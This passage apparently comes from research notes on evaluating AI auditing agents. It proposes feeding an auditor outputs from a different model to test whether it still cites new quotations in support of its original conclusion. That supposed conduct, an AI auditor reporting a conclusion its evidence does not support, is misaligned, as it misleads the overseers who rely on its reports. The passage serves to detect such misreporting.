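A further run could give the auditor real tool outputs from a different model. An auditor that reads its evidence should describe that model's behaviour or report that the evidence doesn't fit. If it still supports its original conclusion with new quotations, the conclusion probably came from what it expected to find.
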